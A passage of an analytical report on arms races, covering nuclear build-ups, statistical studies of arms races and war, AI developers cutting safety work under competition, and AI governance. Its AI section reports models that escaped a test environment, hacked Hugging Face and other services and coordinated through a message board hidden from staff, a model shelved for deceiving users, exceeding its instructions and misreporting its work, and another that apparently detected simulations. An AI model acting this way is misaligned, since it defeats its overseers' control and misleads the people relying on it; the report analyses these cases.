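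The point about warheads and missiles is a good one, but China may have been responding to American missile defences. Kristensen and Norris suggested in 2013 that better American defences could lead China to put several warheads on each missile. Trump's planned "Golden Dome" defence system, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, would give both China and Russia another reason to add weapons. Williams also recommends that the United States somewhat expand its arsenal because of what Russia and China have done. If the United States does this and they respond, the three countries will be in a race by her own definition.

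RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) expects no immediate arms race on the Cold War scale, because Washington and Moscow are more confident than they were then that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. The specialists in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* mostly expect a slow race. One of them, Jane Vaynman, asks why anyone would believe that the United States could increase its number of nuclear weapons without Russia and China doing the same.

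Two of this report's three conditions for an uncontrolled race are easy to judge. No binding limit is in force, and no two of the three countries could stop the third from building weapons. The first condition, that each country's pace depends on the others', is disputed.

Whether the United States and Russia add warheads to their existing missiles is a better test of a nuclear race than whether they deploy new missiles and submarines. Governments planned most of the new weapons long before New START ended. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and Russia's Sarmat more than eight, so their arrival dates will reflect contractors' progress more than rivalry. Both countries have thousands of warheads in storage, and CFR cites estimates that the United States could deploy another 1,900 within a decade. An early sign would be the reopening of missile tubes on American submarines,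 for which Congress has provided $62 million. If the United States reopens them and Russia, having held steady until then, adds warheads soon afterwards, the evidence of a race will be much stronger. If Russia adds warheads first, or doesn't react, the evidence will be weaker.

China's pace is a second test of whether nuclear arsenals grow through action and reaction. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would take about 75 to 95 new ones a year. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 in 2025. One year of an uncertain estimate is weak evidence, and past forecasts about China have been both too high and too low. But if growth stays slow while American deployments rise, China is probably building towards a goal of its own. Faster growth after the United States adds warheads would support the action-and-reaction account.

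Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. A freeze by the United States and Russia would help show whether China has been expanding its forces in response to theirs. If China then slowed down, that would suggest it had been, and if it carried on at the same pace, that it had not.

Nuclear arsenals are harder to observe than they were ten years ago. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries, so New START allowed on-site inspections. For three years before the treaty ended, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START negotiations, told CFR that the range of intelligence estimates will widen without inspections and that commanders will "probably ask for more stuff". A build-up prompted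 by this uncertainty could look like a response to a rival even if the rival had done nothing.

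## Statistics on arms races and war

The race between European armies ended in the First World War, while the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union ended without the two fighting directly. To find out which outcome is more common, political scientists sort past disputes in which states threatened or used force by whether both sides had been building up their forces beforehand, then compare how often the disputes in each group became wars.

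### Four counts

Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Later researchers never found anything close to this, and Wallace's method explains much of the difference. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to find how fast it was growing, and then multiplied the two countries' growth rates. If both countries' spending grows at 10 percent a year, they score 100. But they also score 100 if one grows at 50 percent and the other at 2 percent, so a one-sided build-up could count as an arms race. Other researchers could not check how often this happened, because Wallace never published the scores.

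Wallace's list of disputes probably inflated the result more. He treated each pair of enemies in the two world wars as a separate case, and these pairs supplied most of his evidence. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. Both had already been at war with other countries for years, so their spending can't show whether a peacetime race leads to war.

Splitting a war into pairs of enemies can greatly change the share of arms races that appear to end in war. Suppose 3 of 13 arms races, or 23 percent, end in war. If one of those wars was between an alliance of four countries and an alliance of three, it contains 12 pairs of enemies. Counting each pair as a separate race and a separate war changes the figure to 14 of 24, or 58 percent, even though no more wars took place.

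Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and built a different index that separated mutual build-ups from one-sided ones. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three quarters of the wars followed no such build-up. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent link between mutual build-ups and war.

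Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. Every combination showed a link between build-ups and war, and leaving out the disputed country pairs from the world wars hardly changed this. Sample also found that in many arms races that Wallace and Diehl had both classed as peaceful, the countries fought each other within five years. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a five-year window would also catch some wars between countries that had not been arming.

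Newer data cover 2,324 confrontations between "strategic rivals", pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors. A confrontation counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. The measure of build-ups is still provisional, but the result is similar to Sample's.

| Count | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one | Wars expected after a build-up if it made no difference |
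|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 7.4 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.8 |
| Sample, using Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 6.4 |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 8.2 |

The last column gives the number of wars expected if each count's wars were spread evenly over all its disputes. In Sample's count, for example, 31 of 257 disputes became wars, so the 53 disputes with build-ups would have produced about 6.4 wars if build-ups made no difference, but they produced 14.

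Diehl and Sample disagreed about the conclusion, but their figures for disputes after a build-up are almost the same, 23 and 26 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from the number of cases. Diehl's gap could easily be due to chance, because he had only 13 build-ups. If the same percentages had come from four times as many disputes, the gap would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

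Excluding Wallace's results, disputes that follow a mutual build-up seem to be two or three times as likely to become wars as other disputes. Roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up still did not become wars. Most wars began without a mutual build-up (17 of 31 in Sample's count and 180 of 200 in the newer data).

### Disputes that never happened, and rivals who were already hostile

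A list of disputes leaves out every dispute that an arms race prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race, 10 of them have a dispute, and 3 of the disputes become wars. Another 100 pairs don't race, 50 of them have a dispute, and 5 of the disputes become wars. The pairs that raced had fewer wars, but researchers who studied only the disputes might conclude that racing is dangerous, because 30 percent of disputes became wars after a race and only 10 percent did otherwise.

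Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without first checking whether the rivals had a dispute. Their data could therefore have shown arms races deterring conflict, but rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars. This is better evidence than any of the four counts above, including the newest, which also starts from confrontations that had already begun.

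A statistical link between arms races and war doesn't prove that arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if having weapons tempted a government to attack. It would be indirect if arming created mistrust that led to more disputes, some of which became wars. It would be spurious if hostility led states to arm and also to fight, and the arming itself made no difference.

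Arms races can be strongly correlated with war without causing it. Suppose 100 pairs of states are bitter enemies. Half of them race, and 20 percent go to war whether they race or not. Another 900 pairs are on better terms. Of these, 5 percent race, and 2 percent go to war either way. Overall, about 11 percent of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl pointed to long rivalry as such a common cause. Gibler and colleagues had partly allowed for this by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation. But some rivals are much more hostile than others, and hostility is hard to measure except by the arming and fighting it is supposed to explain. If rivalry accounts for most of the link, limits on weapons will prevent few wars unless the rivalry also eases.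 An arms race could still be a useful warning sign, which was the more modest of Wallace's two conclusions in 1979.

The link also seems to depend on which states are racing and when. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the work to smaller states. Mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor power. After the Second World War, the pattern among major powers disappeared, and the patterns for the other two pairings changed substantially. Disputes over territory were much more likely than other disputes to become wars in nearly all circumstances.

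Nuclear weapons may explain why the link between arms races and war broke after 1945, since they make a war between major powers so destructive. But these powers have hardly fought one another since then, and with so few wars, the statistics can't show whether nuclear weapons, alliances or something else was responsible. The evidence that races between great powers end in war therefore comes almost entirely from before the nuclear age.

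### One country's budget is not a race

The largest recent study of arming and conflict suggests the opposite. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) collected data on 161 countries over 75 years to test whether a country was more likely to be in a conflict after raising its military spending. They compared each country with itself at other times, so that permanently hostile neighbours would not distort the result.

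The study found no rise in conflict in the first few years after spending increased. Ten years after a 12 percent increase, the average size of a yearly change, the chance of conflict was about 2 percent lower than its usual level of 26 percent, a fall of about half a percentage point. But when the countries in a conflict together spent 12 percent more, battle deaths rose by 1.8 percent, or about 22 people a year.

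These results don't contradict Sample or Gibler and colleagues as much as they seem to, because most of the conflicts were civil wars. Countries were in a civil conflict in 24 percent of the yearly observations and in a conflict with another state in only 3 percent. When Benmelech and Monteiro separated the two kinds, higher spending was followed by fewer civil conflicts and had no discernible effect on conflicts between states. A stronger army may well discourage rebels, but that is not evidence that it discourages a rival in an arms race.

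A rise in one country's spending is also different from a mutual build-up. If a state raises its budget by half and its rival does nothing, it becomes stronger and the rival may be less willing to fight. If the rival matches the increase, both have paid for more weapons and neither has gained an advantage. The first case could make war less likely and the second more likely, and a study of single countries would average them together. Benmelech and Monteiro also removed whatever affected all countries in the same year. This sensibly excludes worldwide trends, but it would also hide much of the effect of an arms race that involved most of the world at once.

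They also studied pairs of countries, using each pair's combined spending. This still doesn't identify a race, because if two rivals each spend 100, their total rises to 220 whether both add 10 or one adds 20. Higher combined spending had no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries. It was associated with less conflict ten years later, but only when the definition of conflict included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies.

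Benmelech and Monteiro argue that their estimates, if anything, make military spending look too harmful, since governments that expect a war spend more beforehand. That is a good point, but other influences could bias the estimates the other way. A government that gets better at collecting taxes, for example, can afford a larger army and may also face fewer rebellions. The finding of no short-run rise in conflict also depends partly on data from recent decades. When the data end in 1997 or any earlier year, higher spending is associated with more conflict in the short run, although the estimated effect had been shrinking since the 1970s.

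Their data begin after the Second World War, while much of the evidence that arms races precede wars comes from earlier years. Their main results also pool countries of every size, so they do not test Sample's finding that the link disappeared among major powers after that war.

### One war, hundreds of cases

Nearly all this research treats arms races and wars as events between two states, which is its most serious problem when applied to races among many parties. This problem affected Wallace's figures, and leaving out a few doubtful pairs doesn't remove it.

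Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, point out that counting wars by pairs of countries turns the two world wars into more than 500 wars, over half of the twentieth century's total. Standard methods then treat these wars as independent of one another, after controlling for factors such as each pair's military strength and type of government. Germany's war with Poland in 1939 and Britain's war with Germany would be separate events, although Britain gave the invasion of Poland as its main reason for fighting.

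Counting by pairs multiplies arms races in the same way. Britain and France both armed against Germany in the 1930s, so the pair "Britain and France" had two rising budgets, even though neither was arming against the other. If six countries build up their forces at once, there are 15 pairs with a mutual build-up, however few of those countries are responding to each other. Counting only pairs of rivals removes many of the false pairs, but it still splits a race among three rivals into three separate races, and so misses the three-way instability that Richardson's equations describe.

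Counting by pairs also makes results look more certain than they are. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) reanalysed 22 studies of pairs from a leading journal, accounting for the relation between pairs that share a member. The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were on average about half as large as they should have been. Even so, 67 percent of the statistically significant findings remained significant. Carlson and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on the problem, because their correction doesn't cover links between pairs that share no member, such as two opposing alliances.

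Those studies covered many subjects, so their average is only a rough guide to how fragile the counts in arms race research are. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Sample's about 3 times in 10,000. If the true uncertainty were twice as large, chance would produce such a gap about 7 times in 100, and the result would no longer pass the usual test of statistical significance. The newer data on rivals would still pass, at about 3 times in 100.

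Benmelech and Monteiro's analysis of pairs has the same weakness. Events in a large country such as the United States could affect many pairs at once and make the standard errors too small, which would make the result look more certain than it is. They acknowledge that this could happen, but wrongly say it would "render our inference more cautious".

Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, used simulations to show that splitting an event among many states into pairs also biases the estimates themselves, a problem that larger standard errors can't fix. The alternative is to study whole groups of states, but two hundred countries form 19,900 pairs, about 1.3 million groups of three and almost 65 million groups of four. Poast's solution, which he demonstrated on the formation of alliances, is to keep every group in which the event happened and sample the groups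 in which it didn't. A similar study of arms races could test whether races among three or four states end in war more often than races between two, which counts by pairs cannot do.

### How other countries join a war

Research on how wars spread treats each war as a single event. Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and concluded that a war almost never grows beyond two countries unless some of those involved already have alliances. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, alliances preceded 91 percent of the 35 wars with three or more countries and 58 percent of the 55 wars with two. Rivalries preceded about two thirds of the larger wars, so countries often joined wars that did not grow out of a long rivalry.

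By these percentages, about 64 of the 90 wars followed an alliance, and half of those drew in a third country. Only about 3 of the roughly 26 other wars did. Wars that followed an alliance were therefore about four times as likely to spread.

Some of that difference may have other causes. Governments choose allies whose quarrels already concern them, and might have joined some of these wars without a treaty. Every country in the Second World War had at least one alliance, which makes it hard to say what alliances contributed. A list of wars also leaves out any war that an alliance prevented, just as a list of disputes leaves out any that an arms race prevented.

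In earlier work, Cranmer and Desmarais found that two states in conflict with the same third state are unlikely to be at war with each other. A war among many countries therefore tends to have two sides, even if the countries had been arming against several rivals before it began. Austria-Hungary and Italy, for example, built battleships partly against each other before 1914, but Italy entered the war in 1915 on the side of Britain, France and Russia.

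## How AI companies have behaved under competition

In the 2013 model of AI races, a single number represents a developer's level of precaution. A real company could take fewer precautions by giving testers less time, moving computing power from safety to capability research, releasing a model before reporting on its dangers, or weakening its promises. There are documented examples of all four, but they don't by themselves show that competition was the cause. A company without competitors might also cut testing to save money or please investors. We need some reason to think the company would have chosen differently without competition before blaming competition for its choice.

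### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure from competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

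Competition explains the short deadlines for AI safety tests better than it explains the automation of those tests. OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, that new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". It kept slower investigations by experts as an occasional check. A monopolist with the same methods would probably have automated its tests too. But automated tests mostly find dangers that somebody thought to test for, and a monopolist would have lost little by giving its experts a few more weeks to look for others.

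An earlier case is more closely linked to a particular rival. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 because Google was due to present new models the next day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI had told the Washington Post in 2024 that the launch was stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. If the allegation is true, the rushed launch is hard to explain without competition, since saving money would not require launching the day before Google's event.

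Companies can also speed up without cutting safety work. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. OpenAI said the model had been in development for months. The company reportedly took staff and money for the code red from projects such as advertising and shopping. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI responds to competition from Google, but weak evidence that it cuts safety work to do so.

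### Reports that arrive after the model

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each important model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report in August.

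Particle's *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* describes similar criticism of OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The day after the release, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, so it did not break this promise.

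A company may finish its tests on time but publish the results late, so customers and outside researchers can't judge the tests before people start using the model. Competition only partly explains the delay. It gives a company a reason to release a model early, but writing up finished tests takes little work compared with training a model, so a late report may mean that the company didn't treat it as important.

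Safety reports have been even rarer in China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6 percent of which (about 31) came with a safety report. Several of these developers then became more careful in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They did this while competing hard with each other and with American companies. However, Chinese officials had recently announced plans for an AI law, and some of the companies may have been preparing for it.

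### Computing power

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, which makes this the hardest of the four changes to document. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is not clear evidence of the effect of competition, because a company would want to sell products even without rivals.

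In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI staff later said the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that employees didn't know about (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some training and other runs in which models could use tools.

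OpenAI now requires much wider monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. That overstates the amount, because the 20 percent doesn't apply to everything a cluster does. The amount is still large, and a company that skipped this monitoring could do more research with the same chips.

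*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The warnings are evidence that people in the company saw a danger, but they don't show whether executives ignored it because they were in a hurry, because of the cost or because they didn't believe it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has reported one incident. All three companies may have been rushing, but they were also using similar technology, and possibly none of them knew how easily such models could escape.

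### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers have published policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs better protection than one that couldn't. Three of these policies have allowed the developer to use weaker safeguards if its rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework for cases where another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of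 the new framework, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

The table compares the clauses.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it still undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Meet the three conditions above |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly | Consult governments |
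| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival is reaching a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals are moving ahead without strong safeguards | Match rivals' safety efforts |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt the same protections | No specific conditions |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed, but they don't limit the combined risk when many companies have similar clauses. Suppose a reckless developer raises the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack from 1 to 10 percent, and each of five careful companies would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could honestly conclude that its half point wasn't a meaningful increase, but together they would add 2.5 points. The rule about staying more protective doesn't prevent this, because it compares each company only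 with the reckless one.

Anthropic made the larger change. Its original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement on 24 February 2026. TIME reported that Anthropic instead promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

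Anthropic itself named its rivals as the reason for dropping its safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main justification was that the level of risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes the policy's argument that a pause by one developer "could result in a world that is less safe" if the others carried on without strong protections.

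This is the reasoning in Tan's model, where holding back prevents nothing because somebody else goes ahead. A company without rivals couldn't reason this way, so competition very probably contributed to the decision. It may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. And a company with investors to satisfy has a motive to drop a promise that costs it money and to blame somebody else for dropping it. The change may also have been smaller than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

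Giving up the promise has a drawback even if Anthropic would never have needed to pause. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing promise leads competitors to slow down. A promise that depends on what the others do can't have that effect, because each company is waiting for another to move first.

### Two times that OpenAI held back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. At that level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

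OpenAI then stopped one important kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Other work on Astra continued where it met stricter security rules. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and the company released the model that month with extra safeguards.

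The hacking of Hugging Face and OpenAI's own written rule explain the slowdown better than pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders, which TechSpot links to it. Just over a week before OpenAI described its pause on 18 August, Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. But OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, probably before the threat. The rule seems to have mattered, since it specified what OpenAI should do at a time when stopping was expensive. However, the rule was not ready when it was needed. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but in August 2026 it was still preparing the update.

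The second case came a few weeks later. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra early in September and Sol and Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In separate tests, it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what a user had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done.

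OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best recent evidence that competition doesn't always decide what AI companies do, because a company that always put speed first would have released the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual event for developers, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

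It is less clear how far this case generalises. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and kept it on sale even though that model had problems too. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the same day, which found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

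The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but whose danger they couldn't see, while a rival was clearly ahead.

Cancelling a release also does nothing about risks inside the company. The models that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This monitoring addresses the internal risks more directly than cancelling a release does.

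*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's strongest public model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. This keeps a dangerous tool from most people who might misuse it. Anthropic loses few sales, because most customers don't need what Fable refuses to do, so competition is a much weaker obstacle to these safeguards than to a pause. But the safeguards don't slow the development of more capable models, or protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing.

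### Customers, courts and staff

OpenAI faced mixed pressure from customers over GPT-6.1 Astra, because they wanted a newer model but would probably have disliked one that deceived them. Investors have mixed interests too. Jackson sees signs that talk of unsafe models is worrying them, while Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares the company some pressure from the stock market, but its private investors will also expect a return.

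Lawsuits can have quick effects. About a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls to ChatGPT. The family could identify the product, the harm and the company responsible, and newspapers around the world covered the story. A court can do less about a disaster that hasn't happened yet, or one that would cause more damage than the company could pay for. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for 14 percent at most, so even a court that worked perfectly would leave it with too little reason to be careful.

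Employees know more about a company's safety work than customers do. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. Their argument was mainly about profit, which would tempt a company with no competitors too, and they were supporting a case brought by the owner of a competitor. They may still be right, but these are reasons to look for other evidence. Thorbecke reports that current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Companies compete for these people as well as for customers, which gives staff some power to insist on caution.

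### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

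1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start".

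Some signatories were already doing parts of what the accord describes. OpenAI's 2025 framework already provided for safety testing and a board committee on safety. The outside auditor is a bigger change, because OpenAI had promised independent tests only where it considered them necessary and they were "available and feasible". The accord could make more difference at companies that had weaker arrangements, if they keep to it.

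Audits might have caught the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July. They could also give each company some assurance that its rivals weren't saving money by skipping the same controls. But a company can pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are also missing from it.

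OpenAI has since asked for more in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the leading developers and government measures that change their incentives. A company in a stag hunt would want this, since it could then slow down without falling behind. But a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same request, knowing that agreement was unlikely. Pausing training and cancelling a model are better evidence of what OpenAI wants, because both require a sacrifice.

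### State laws as common rules

Three American states have gone further than the White House by passing laws that bind large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028.

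These laws deal well with some of the conduct described above. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, so a delay like the one with Grok 4 would now be illegal. Obeying doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, because its rivals have to publish too. Illinois will make the accord's third layer a legal duty for the companies its law covers.

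The state laws are much weaker as limits on a race. The common rule in the 2013 model fixed a high level of safety for every team, but the state laws mostly leave that level to the developer. California lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could use its clause about rivals, and Anthropic could give up its promise to pause, without breaking the law. OpenAI also sets out its legal duties in a separate document. *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that OpenAI's older framework may go beyond what the law requires, which suggests that the company could relax those extra measures without legal consequences.

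The fines are also small. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of that. A company that expected to gain even a day's lead by breaking the rules could easily afford the fine. Bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. A developer that gives away its models' weights and earns less than $500 million a year would escape New York's requirements, however capable its models were.

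## How states compete over AI and military AI

California can punish a developer in San Francisco, but not one in Hangzhou, for hiding an accident. American politicians often give this as a reason to regulate lightly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned in September 2026 that with heavy regulation "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His warning assumes that the two countries are pursuing the same goal.

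### One race or several

The main evidence against a single race is that the US and China seem to want different things from AI. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Chan and R. David Edelman of MIT both reject the idea of one race between the two countries. Chan describes a race to AGI among American companies, which he thinks drives their enormous spending on data centres. Both countries can succeed at putting AI into their factories, even if a race to AGI might have a winner.

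This may be a difference of emphasis more than of aims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but finds that China has not played down its state-backed pursuit of AGI. China is following several routes, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and robots. According to another CSET paper, influential Chinese scientists think robots could address the weaknesses of language models, which learn how words relate to each other without any experience of the world. A robotics programme that looks purely practical may therefore also be an attempt to reach AGI. Chan attributes part of China's interest in cheap, efficient models to its shortage of chips and money, so its priorities could change if it had more of both.

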